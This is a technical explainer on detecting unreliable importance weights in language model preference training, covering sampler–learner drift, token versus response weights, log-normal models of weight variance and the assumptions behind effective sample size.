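# Detecting unreliable importance weights in language model preference training

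## What importance weights do in preference training

In preference training, developers adjust an already trained language model so that it produces the responses people prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preference data, and optimise the language model by generating responses and scoring them with the reward model. Developers now use much the same procedure for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, with the result of that check replacing the reward model's score.

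Generating responses for the third step is slow, so training systems often update a model on responses from an older or slightly different version of it. Importance weights correct for the difference. Each weight measures how much more or less likely the current model is to produce a given response than the version that produced it. The weights stay near one and the correction is minor while the two versions are similar. As the versions diverge, a few responses can carry almost all the weight, and the update may differ greatly from the one the method is supposed to make.

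### From a language model to a policy gradient

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Reinforcement learning calls such a rule for choosing actions a policy. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is a product:

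$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training aims to raise the average reward $R(x,y)$ over the responses the model itself would generate. The gradient of that average is $\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y \mid x)$, and because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, it is again an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

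This is the policy gradient, where $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better a response or token scored than a baseline. Following the gradient makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Using the advantage instead of the raw reward reduces noise without changing the average gradient. A baseline that is the same for every response multiplies $\sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

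That argument assumes that the responses come from $\pi$. Lambert shows that when they come from another policy, the corresponding term no longer vanishes, and an unweighted update gains a component that depends on the advantages only through their average. This component is therefore the same regardless of which responses were better than others, as long as the average is unchanged.

### The training loop

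Two widely used algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), follow the same basic cycle. Generation software produces a batch of responses, and a reward model or checker scores them. The system then turns the scores into advantages. PPO trains a separate network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses that prediction as its baseline. GRPO has no value function. It generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training software then takes one or more optimiser steps on the batch and copies the new model weights back to the generation software, which starts on the next batch.

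The sampler is the policy that generated the responses (also called the behaviour policy or rollout policy), and the learner is the policy that the optimiser is updating. The goal is to estimate the learner's gradient. In theory, the two policies are the same model at the first optimiser step on a batch, but they differ after that step. Lambert reports that one to four gradient steps per batch are common. PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between the learner and an older policy, which limits how far one batch can move the learner.

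### The importance sampling identity

The policy gradient is an average over the learner's responses, while the batch holds the sampler's. One line of algebra connects them. For a target distribution $p$, a sampling distribution $q$ and any function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f(y)] = \sum_y p(y) f(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[w(y) f(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

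The identity requires $q(y) > 0$ wherever $p(y) f(y)$ is not zero. If the learner can produce a response that the sampler cannot, reweighting the batch cannot correct for its absence.

In practice one has $n$ samples from $q$, and there are two standard ways to average them. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures, presents both:

$$\text{plain: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i \qquad\qquad \text{self-normalised: } \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

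The plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the target, but the estimate from a single batch can still be far off. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the sampled weights instead of $n$. Statisticians need it when they know $p$ or $q$ only up to a constant factor, which *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) illustrates with Bayesian posterior distributions. It is generally biased, though the bias typically becomes negligible as the sample grows. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), which uses self-normalised weights to train a language model, gives the bias of its gradient estimate as order $1/N$ for $N$ candidate responses.

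Suppose four samples have weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.5, and $f$ is 0 for the first three and 1 for the last. The plain estimate is 6.5/4, or about 1.63, which is impossible for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. The self-normalised estimate is 6.5/8, or about 0.81. It stays within the range of the observed values because it is a weighted average whose weights sum to one. The fourth sample still has 81% of the total weight under either formula. When $f$ is a gradient, the two estimates from one batch point in the same direction and differ only in length, so self-normalising can stabilise the size of an update without making it less dependent on one response.

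Language model training can compute both probabilities in an importance weight in full, so normalising the weights is optional. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), part of the documentation for an open-source training library, describes a form of normalisation that caps large weights and then divides each weight by the batch mean. The library leaves this normalisation off by default.

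### Token ratios and response weights

Taking the learner $\pi$ as the target and the sampler $\mu$ as the sampling distribution gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[W(y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each token ratio $r_t$ is the learner's probability of one token divided by the sampler's, given the same preceding text. Their product $W$, the response weight, is the exact importance weight of the response. Li's derivation also covers a model that acts in an environment, for instance by calling a tool. The probabilities of the environment's replies cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

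An invented three-token response shows the arithmetic:

| Token | Sampler's probability | Learner's probability | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| need | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| light | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Whole response | 0.0800 | 0.0528 | 0.66 |

The learner is about two thirds as likely as the sampler to produce this response, so the response has a weight of 0.66 in the average. Two of the three tokens have become more likely, but the middle one has become half as likely, which outweighs the two increases. Software adds the logarithms of the token ratios and exponentiates the sum, which gives the same result without multiplying thousands of small numbers.

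The software has to treat the weight as a constant when it differentiates the loss $-W A \log \pi$. Otherwise, as Li points out, the result contains an extra term from the gradient of the weight, which is not part of the policy gradient. PPO avoids this problem by differentiating only the ratio, since $\nabla r = r\,\nabla \log \pi$ already has the right form.

PPO and the usual implementation of GRPO weight each token by its own ratio and leave out the ratios of the other tokens in the response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies this as a first-order approximation, which is valid only while the sampler and learner remain close.

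Not every method of preference training uses importance weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its standard loss contains probability ratios, but they compare the model being trained with a frozen reference model, whichever model generated the pairs. Lambert classes DPO as off-policy by default, meaning that it trains on responses the current model did not generate, but it does not reweight those responses. Unreliable importance weights are therefore a problem only for methods that weight responses by the probabilities of the model that generated them, or that use a ratio as a substitute for doing so.

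### Why the sampler and the learner differ

The simplest cause is taking several optimiser steps on one batch. Graphics processors generate text efficiently only when they work on many responses at once, so it helps to generate a large batch and split it into $G$ portions, one per step. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) call the number of optimiser steps between the two policies the lag. The first portion has a lag of zero and the last a lag of $G-1$. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems this way, 32 steps per batch was the largest stable setting, and training diverged at 64.

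Asynchronous generation adds to the lag. Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, and if the whole system waits for the slowest response, most of the hardware sits idle. Many systems therefore generate and train at the same time, on separate processors. Piché and colleagues also send new model weights to the generation software in the middle of a response, so a single response contains tokens from several versions of the model. The denominator of each token's ratio must be that token's probability under the version that generated it.

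Even with no lag, the two policies can assign different probabilities to the same token. Generation usually runs on software built for speed, such as vLLM, while gradients come from a separate training framework, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded identical model weights into both and found significantly different token probabilities. For certain tokens, one system gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, trace such gaps to differences in numerical routines, precision and how each system divides the model across processors. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, widen the gap when the two systems route a token to different sub-networks.

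Some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. If the software reports the probabilities from before this step, the denominator of every ratio is wrong. Discarding tokens also breaks the support condition, because the learner may still give the discarded tokens some probability.

### Policy lag and engine mismatch

A third probability separates these causes. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the training software's probability computed with the sampler's model weights. Then

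$$\log r_t = \underbrace{\log \pi(y_t \mid \cdot) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \cdot)}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \cdot) - \log \mu(y_t \mid \cdot)}_{\text{engine mismatch}}$$

The middle quantity cancels, so the two parts add up exactly to the log ratio. Policy lag comes from updates made since the response was generated, and engine mismatch comes from differences between the two pieces of software. If the training software had given "need" a probability of 0.19 before any update, its log ratio of −0.693 would be the sum of a lag of −0.642 and a mismatch of −0.051.

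This requires one extra forward pass, in which the training software runs the finished response through the model with the sampler's weights and records the probabilities. In a synchronous loop, those weights are still in place when the batch arrives, but in an asynchronous one they may be gone. Guan and colleagues describe three ways to recover the exact values. A system can store old copies of the model, which takes memory and repeated loading. It can keep a separate model running just for this purpose, which takes hardware. Or it can interrupt generation before each update and process the unfinished responses while the old weights are still loaded, which causes stalls. Systems that avoid these demands construct a middle policy by interpolating between sampler and learner. The two factors still multiply to the right total, but neither measures the quantity it is named for, and Guan and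 colleagues prove that limits on the factors are equivalent to shifted limits on the total ratio.

The middle policy can also anchor PPO's clipping, separately from the policy that generated the data. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) made this separation and showed that training on old data quickly degrades without it. The anchor can have more recent weights than the sampler, but then some of the policy lag moves into the factor that is meant to hold only engine mismatch.

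Engine mismatch and policy lag behave differently over time. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained two small models for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With a sampler running at 8-bit precision, engine mismatch stayed near 0.02 per token in log probability, or about a 2% difference in probability. With a 16-bit sampler that kept its initial weights throughout, mismatch was below 0.001, while policy lag grew roughly a hundredfold. The learner's own updates produce the lag, and any error the correction leaves in one update carries into the next. These runs used automatic checking, as did the mathematics runs of Piché and colleagues, so neither set shows how large mismatch and lag become when the reward is learned from human preferences.

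### Failure without a visible error

An update is silently untrustworthy when it is finite and the usual logs look normal, but the weighted average behind it is far from the gradient it is meant to estimate. This can happen without any arithmetic failure, because any set of positive weights yields an average, and capping the weights keeps that average at a reasonable size.

Owen gives an example from outside machine learning: estimating the probability that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days. The estimate used 10,000 simulated projects drawn from a distribution with task times four times as long. One simulated project held 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size, a standard measure, was only about five. Someone who saw only the resulting estimate would have had no reason to doubt it.

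Training logs are no more revealing by default. The mean reward of a batch describes the sampler's responses and doesn't measure how the coming update will change the learner. In GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero, so the loss tends to stay near zero in both good and bad runs. A logged ratio can also mislead if its denominator uses probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of the sampler's own, which Li's verl documentation lists as a common mistake. The ratio then starts at exactly one for every token, however large the engine mismatch.

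Measuring the distance between the two policies can also miss large differences between them if the measurement uses only text that the sampler generated. A learner can stay close to the sampler on that text and still behave very differently on the responses it would now write itself. Li and colleagues report training collapses that one such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the sampler's text, did not detect.

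## How small token differences produce very unequal response weights

Small differences between the sampler and the learner at each token can produce a large difference over a whole response, because the response weight is the product of all the token ratios. Suppose the sampler gives two tokens a 50% chance each at every position, while the learner gives one 52.25% and the other 47.75%. Each token ratio is then either 1.045 or 0.955, with equal probability.

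Token ratios within 4.5% of one can produce response weights that differ by a factor of roughly 320. A 1,000-token response has a weight of 0.36 if the learner favours 500 of its tokens, 6.5 if it favours 532, and 0.02 if it favours 468. The last two counts are two standard deviations from the mean, so about one response in twenty is at least this extreme.

### The log-normal model

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log W = \sum_t \log r_t$. If the terms are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum has variance $T\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of the length $T$. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive this growth in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* and report seeing it during training. Sums of many small terms also tend towards a normal distribution, which suggests modelling $\log W$ as normal with mean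 $m$ and variance $v$.

The mean follows from the variance. Averaged over the sampler's responses, the weights must equal one, since $\sum_y \mu(y)\,\pi(y)/\mu(y) = \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$. The exponential of a normal variable has mean $\exp(m + v/2)$, so $m = -v/2$. Three quantities then depend on $v$ alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2] = e^{v}, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_\mu[-\log W] = \frac{v}{2}, \qquad \frac{(\mathbb{E}_\mu[W])^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]} = e^{-v}$$

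The middle quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from sampler to learner, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last quantity, the usable fraction, is the effective sample size divided by the batch size when the batch is large.

KL divergence adds up along a response. If each token contributes 0.001 nats, which is almost exactly the figure in the two-token example, 1,000 tokens contribute 1 nat. Then $v = 2$ and the usable fraction is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. A batch of 512 responses is worth about 69. Longer responses with the same drift per token fare much worse:

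| Length in tokens | Divergence (nats) | $v$ | Median weight | Second moment | Usable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 7.4 | 13.5% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.14 | 55 | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.007 | 22,000 | 0.005% |

At 5 nats, about 22,000 of the sampler's responses would be needed to match one drawn from the learner. Under the model, half of the total weight belongs to responses whose log weight is above $+v/2$, which is $\sqrt{v}$ standard deviations above the mean. About 8% of the sampler's responses are above that threshold at 1 nat. At 5 nats, only about one in 1,300 is, so a batch of 512 will usually contain none.

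Measured drift can reach this range. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected the log response weights of 217,454 responses over a mathematics training run and found a standard deviation of about 0.0304 times the square root of the length. That makes $v$ about 0.92 at 1,000 tokens, where the model gives a usable fraction of 40%, and 9.2 at 10,000 tokens, where it gives 0.01%. The constant may be quite different when a learned reward model scores the responses.

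Factors other than length also affect $v$. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, note that when a system updates the sampler mid-response, the later tokens usually come from a policy closer to the learner, in which case $v$ grows more slowly towards the end of the response.

### Where the normal model fails

In practice, a few tokens can account for most of the drift, contrary to the model's assumption that many tokens each contribute a little. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rare token whose probability rises from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. Its ratio of 100 adds 4.6 to the log weight, but the divergence at that position is only about 0.0009 nats.

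Suppose one such rare token is possible at every position in a 1,000-token response. The total divergence is then about 0.94 nats, close to the 1 nat in the table. But about 99% of responses contain none of the rare tokens and have a weight of 0.37, while the other 1% have weights of about 37 or more. The second moment of the weights is around $10^{40}$, while the normal model would predict about 7. Roughly half of all batches of 64 responses would contain only the small weights, which are all equal, so these batches would show no sign of a problem.

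A single token can also almost remove a response from the average. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model in which a routing difference leaves one token with a probability of 0.9 under the sampler and 0.001 under the learner. The ratio of learner to sampler probability is about 1/900 (the paper prints the inverse, 900), so the response loses nearly all its weight.

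Mao and colleagues found that their log weights were very close to normal within two standard deviations of the mean, with slightly heavier tails beyond. That fit doesn't show that the normal model gives an accurate second moment for long responses, because the largest contributions to the second moment in the model come from responses about $2\sqrt{v}$ standard deviations above the mean. With their constant, that is 1.9 standard deviations at 1,000 tokens but 6.1 at 10,000, far outside the range where the fit was close.

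Their data also differ from the model in the mean log weight, which they treat as zero at every length because it was small compared with the standard deviation. At 10,000 tokens, the mean should be −4.6 under the model, and a normal distribution centred on zero with the same variance would give an average weight of about 100. Such an average is possible at one length because the weights have to average one only across all lengths combined, but the usable fractions above are rough estimates.

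*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any distribution, the usable fraction is at most $e^{-D'}$, where $D'$ is the KL divergence averaged over the learner's responses. At 1 nat, this limit is 37%. The normal model, in which both directions of the divergence are equal, gives a usable fraction of 13.5%. A training system can directly average only the opposite divergence, $D$, over its batch, and $D$ does not limit the usable fraction in this way. If the learner assigns zero probability to half of the sampler's responses and doubles the probability of the rest, $D$ is infinite but half the batch is still usable.

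### The variance of exact response weights

Exact response weights are unbiased however large the drift, as long as the support condition holds, but their variance can be high. In a series of posts on training collapse, Li and Liu (2025) give this variance as order $(1 + \chi^2_{\max})^T$ and the bias of separate token ratios as order $T^2 \Delta_{\max}$. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) have since corrected several derivations in the first post, but short arguments lead to both orders.

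For the variance, let $W_t$ be the product of the first $t$ ratios. Given the preceding text, a token ratio has mean one under the sampler, so its second moment is one plus its variance. That variance is the chi-squared divergence between the two next-token distributions. If it never exceeds $\chi^2_{\max}$ after any preceding text, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[W_t^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[W_{t-1}^2\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[r_t^2 \mid y_{<t}]\big] \le (1 + \chi^2_{\max})\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[W_{t-1}^2]$$

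Repeating the step $T$ times gives $\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2] \le (1 + \chi^2_{\max})^T$. If advantages and gradients are bounded, this also bounds the variance of the weighted gradient. The upper bound does not require positions to be independent. If they are independent, Zhang and colleagues show that the variance of the weight is exactly $\prod_t (1 + \chi_t^2) - 1$. In the two-token example, $\chi^2$ is about 0.002 at every position, so the second moment is about 7.6 after 1,000 tokens and 25,000 after 5,000.

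Separate token ratios avoid this growth because they are not multiplied together. Under the same assumptions, the second moment of the token-ratio gradient is at most $1 + \chi^2_{\max}$ times the bound with no drift. In the example, that factor is 1.002 for responses of any length.

### The bias of token ratios

A token ratio corrects the choice of one token given the text before it. The text before and after that token still comes from the sampler, and the text after it affects the reward.

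Suppose responses have two tokens, and the sampler starts with A or B equally often while the learner starts with A 90% of the time. The second token should contribute +1 to some component of the gradient after A and −2 after B. The learner's true average is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$. Token ratios don't correct the sampler's even split between A and B, so they give $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$, which has the wrong sign. A larger batch only brings the estimate closer to −0.5.

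To see how this error grows with length, let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two next-token distributions after any preceding text. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference in probability. Assume rewards between 0 and 1, and let $G$ be the largest possible size of $\nabla \log \pi$ for one token. Each earlier token can add at most $\Delta$ to the difference between the sampler's and the learner's distributions of preceding text, so by position $t$ they differ by at most $(t-1)\Delta$. The expected reward from the remaining $T-t$ tokens can similarly be wrong by at most $(T-t)\Delta$. Adding up the resulting errors in the gradient gives

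$$\|\text{bias}\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} G\big[\,2(t-1)\Delta + (T-t)\Delta\,\big] = \tfrac{3}{2}\,G\,T(T-1)\,\Delta$$

which is the order $T^2\Delta_{\max}$ that Li and Liu state. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of tokens in the gradient and the other from the drift that accumulates around each of them.

Token ratios give the exact gradient of a surrogate objective, which scores the learner's token choices on text the sampler wrote. A related bound from Li and colleagues limits the difference between the surrogate's predicted change in reward and the actual change. At position $t$, the expected gain from the learner's choice of token is at most $2\Delta$ in magnitude, and the shift in the preceding text is at most $(t-1)\Delta$. The error at that position is therefore at most $4(t-1)\Delta^2$, and summing over positions gives a total bound of $2T(T-1)\Delta^2$.

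For 4,096 tokens and at most 0.0001 nats of divergence per token, this bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The same authors derive tighter bounds. One grows as $T^{3/2}$ and gives 35, while another grows as $T$ and gives 8.2 if the divergence of the whole response is only 0.01 nats. Both still exceed the maximum reward. These bounds assume the worst case, where every position errs in the same direction, so the actual bias may be far smaller. They also depend on the largest divergence after any possible preceding text, which cannot be determined from a batch of samples.

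Calling token ratios biased assumes that the target is the learner's expected reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats the two estimators as unbiased for different objectives, and *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs*, a blog post, attributes much of the disagreement over them to people conflating the two formulations. The surrogate is a legitimate objective, but improving it is useful only as long as it tracks the reward the learner would earn on its own responses.

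Zhang and colleagues propose an intermediate weight, the product of the ratios up to and including the current token. It corrects for the preceding text and omits the later ratios, which have mean one and would add only noise. In the two-token response, it multiplies the contribution after A by 1.8 and the one after B by 0.2, which restores the correct 0.7. This weight has lower variance than the full response weight, especially for early tokens, but the two are almost the same near the end of a long response. The proof that the estimate is unbiased requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues follow GRPO and give every token the advantage of the finished response. That advantage depends on a continuation the sampler wrote, so the proof does not cover the method they tested.

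### Small and large drift

Both problems can be measured against the total divergence of a response, $D$. In the normal model, the usable fraction under exact weights is $e^{-2D}$. Token ratios are biased partly because the sampler and the learner have different distributions of preceding text, and the distance between those distributions is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. When $D$ is 0.1 nats, the usable fraction is 82% and the distance is at most 0.22. When $D$ is 1 nat, the usable fraction is 13.5% and the distance is at most 0.71. Either method is therefore workable when drift is small, though token ratios are less noisy. When drift is large, both methods are worse and the choice between them matters more.

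Li and Liu consider the token-ratio bias tolerable when the drift comes only from the learner's updates and the algorithm limits it, for instance by clipping. They consider it intolerable when engine mismatch is large, because clipping the learner's updates does not remove differences between two pieces of software. Li's verl documentation therefore recommends response weights when mismatch is significant. In practice these weights are capped because the exact ones have the highest variance when mismatch is large, but the cap reintroduces some bias.

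Experiments do not clearly favour one side. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a lag of ten optimiser steps. Capping response weights at 8 delayed collapse longer than the other clipping and masking methods they tried, but the run still collapsed.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, kept token ratios but discarded whole responses whose average drift per token exceeded a threshold. They reasoned that the surrogate's error depends on drift summed over the response, and that masking one token leaves the context of all the others unchanged. With this threshold, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four. Without it, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, and masking individual tokens led to collapse near update 1,200. The two studies used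 different models, lags and loss functions, so they do not directly compare response weights with token ratios. Hu and colleagues' result does suggest that token ratios can work at moderate lag if the system removes the responses that have drifted furthest. However, the learner gets no signal from those responses, which may include some that it would now write often.

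## Effective sample size and its assumptions

The usable fraction in the log-normal model describes an infinitely large batch. For a real batch of $n$ responses, the standard measure is the effective sample size (ESS):

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

ESS is $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. If $k$ responses have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, ESS is $k$.

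Suppose a batch of eight responses has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 4.0. The weights add up to 8, so their mean is 1, which is its expected value. Their squares add up to 18.98, which gives an ESS of 64/18.98, or about 3.4. The last response holds half the total weight. The other seven alone have an ESS of about 5.4, so adding a valid response to a batch can lower the ESS.

### Kish's survey formula

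The formula comes from survey sampling, where statisticians give some respondents more weight than others to make a sample resemble the population. A survey handbook from the UN Statistics Division credits Leslie Kish (1965) with the term "design effect". The design effect is the variance of an estimate from a complex survey divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. The handbook notes that it differs between estimates from the same survey.

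Kish's formula for the part of the design effect due to weighting is $1 + \text{CV}^2$, where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* describes this formula as the most common one. Dividing $n$ by $1 + \text{CV}^2$ gives the ESS. In the eight-response batch, $\text{CV}^2$ is 1.37, so the ESS is 8/2.37, which is again 3.4.

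The formula is exact if the weights are fixed in advance and the values $Y_i$ are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{ESS}}$$

Owen questions treating the weights as fixed in importance sampling, because each weight comes from the same draw as the value it multiplies. Little and Vartivarian describe a similar limitation for surveys in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, where they call Kish's formula a good approximation when the variable that determines the weights is only weakly associated with the survey outcome. In preference training, a response's text determines its weight, its reward and its gradient, so there is no general reason to expect a weak association.

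### Kong's approximation

In a 1992 technical report, the statistician Augustine Kong defined ESS specifically for importance sampling. It is the number of direct draws from the target that would estimate the average of $f$ as precisely as the $n$ weighted samples do:

$$\text{ESS}_f = n\,\frac{\text{Var}(\text{mean of } n \text{ draws from } p)}{\text{Var}(\text{self-normalised estimate})}$$

This quantity depends on $f$, and both variances are usually unknown, so Kong derived an approximation that uses only the weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the full derivation and lists its assumptions.

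Let $F$ be the average of $f$ under the target $p$. The argument starts by ignoring the bias of the self-normalised estimate, because the squared bias shrinks as $1/n^2$ and the variance only as $1/n$. A Taylor expansion then gives

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2 (f-F)^2\big] = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,(f-F)^2\big]$$

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

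$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,(f-F)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_p[w]\,\text{Var}_p(f) + \text{Cov}_p\big(w,\,(f-F)^2\big)$$

Kong's approximation drops the covariance. The variance of $f$ then cancels from the ratio, and because $\mathbb{E}_p[w] = \mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = 1 + \text{Var}_q(w)$, the result is

$$\text{ESS} \approx \frac{n}{1 + \text{Var}_q(w)}$$

Estimating this expression from the batch gives the formula at the start. Xi'an (2010), in *Effective sample size*, set out that last step in a blog post, the only earlier derivation of it that Elvira and colleagues could find. (Xi'an is Robert's pen name.)

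The dropped covariance measures the dependence between the weights and the quantity being averaged. If responses with large weights also have values far from the average, the covariance is positive and the true ESS is lower than the formula gives; if the covariance is negative, the true ESS is higher. Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994 that there was "no guarantee that the remainder term in this approximation is ignorable", but saw an advantage in a formula that does not involve $f$. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) likewise warns that the error may be substantial, but considers the measure useful when many different functions are of interest. A gradient fits this description because each of its billions of coordinates is a separate function.

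### Second moment and chi-squared divergence

When the weights have mean one, $n/\text{ESS}$ estimates their second moment, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. For the eight-response batch, the estimated second moment is 2.37 and the estimated divergence is 1.37.

This connection gives ESS a meaning that does not depend on Kong's approximation. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) proves that, for any function with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most four times the second moment divided by $n$. In a large batch, this bound is about 4/ESS, so an ESS of 400 limits the root-mean-square error to about 0.1. Conversely, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that if $n$ is far below the second moment, the estimates for some bounded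 functions are likely to have large errors.

ESS is thus a reasonable guide to the worst case over all bounded functions, such as a reward between 0 and 1. A gradient coordinate may have no useful bound, and the results of Agapiou and colleagues for unbounded functions involve higher moments of the weights, which ESS does not measure. Even for bounded functions, *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) cautions that ESS cannot fully describe how well importance sampling performs for a particular function.

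### One value for every reward and gradient coordinate

The formula contains only weights, so a batch has the same ESS for every reward and every gradient coordinate. Suppose the sampler uses an unusual method to solve a problem in 1% of its responses, and the learner uses it in 20%. The two policies are otherwise identical. Each unusual response has a weight of 20, and each ordinary one has a weight of about 0.81. A batch of 500 with five unusual responses has an ESS of 108.

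Suppose one gradient coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability for ordinary responses and zero for unusual ones, while another is zero for ordinary responses and +1 or −1 with equal probability for unusual ones.

| Coordinate varies among | Responses in the batch that inform it | Equivalent number of learner responses | ESS formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses | 495 | 619 | 108 |
| Unusual responses | 5 | 25 | 108 |

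The learner would need to write about 619 responses to produce 495 ordinary ones, but only 25 to produce five unusual ones. For the first coordinate, the batch is better than a fresh one of the same size, but it is nearly useless for the other. A batch of 500 with no unusual responses would have an ESS of 500.

Elvira and colleagues tested the formula on a normal target distribution, using a sampling distribution with the same width but a different mean. When they estimated the target's mean, the formula overstated the true ESS at every shift they tried, and by more as the shift grew. In large samples, a shift of $m$ standard deviations makes the formula overstate the ESS by a factor of $1 + m^2$.

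The same calculation applies to part of the policy gradient. For a small update, the log weight of a response is roughly the dot product of the change in the learner's parameters and $\nabla \log \pi$. Responses with extreme weights therefore tend to have large gradient components along the direction of the update. In the log-normal model, if advantages are independent of the weights and average zero, ESS is too high for that component by a factor of $1 + v$, where $v$ is the variance of the log weights. At 1 nat of divergence, $v$ is 2, so the batch of 512 with an ESS of 69 has an effective sample size of only about 23 for that component.

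Even without drift, a poor estimate can have a high ESS. In another example from Elvira and colleagues, the target and sampling distributions are identical, so ESS always equals $n$, but the relative error in the estimated probability of an event grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Similarly, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 60% of fresh batches of 512 attempts will contain no success, although each batch has an ESS of 512. The true ESS is also 512, because ESS only compares a batch with direct sampling, which may itself be inadequate.

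### Other criticisms

ESS always lies between 1 and $n$, but the quantity it approximates can be zero if the variance of the estimate is infinite, or exceed $n$ if weighted sampling is more precise than direct sampling. Elvira and colleagues regard ESS's failure to detect infinite variance as a major defect. They also show that a low ESS does not prove that an estimate is poor. With a sampling distribution twice as wide as the normal target, the formula gives 66% of $n$ in large samples, but the true value for estimating the mean is about 116%.

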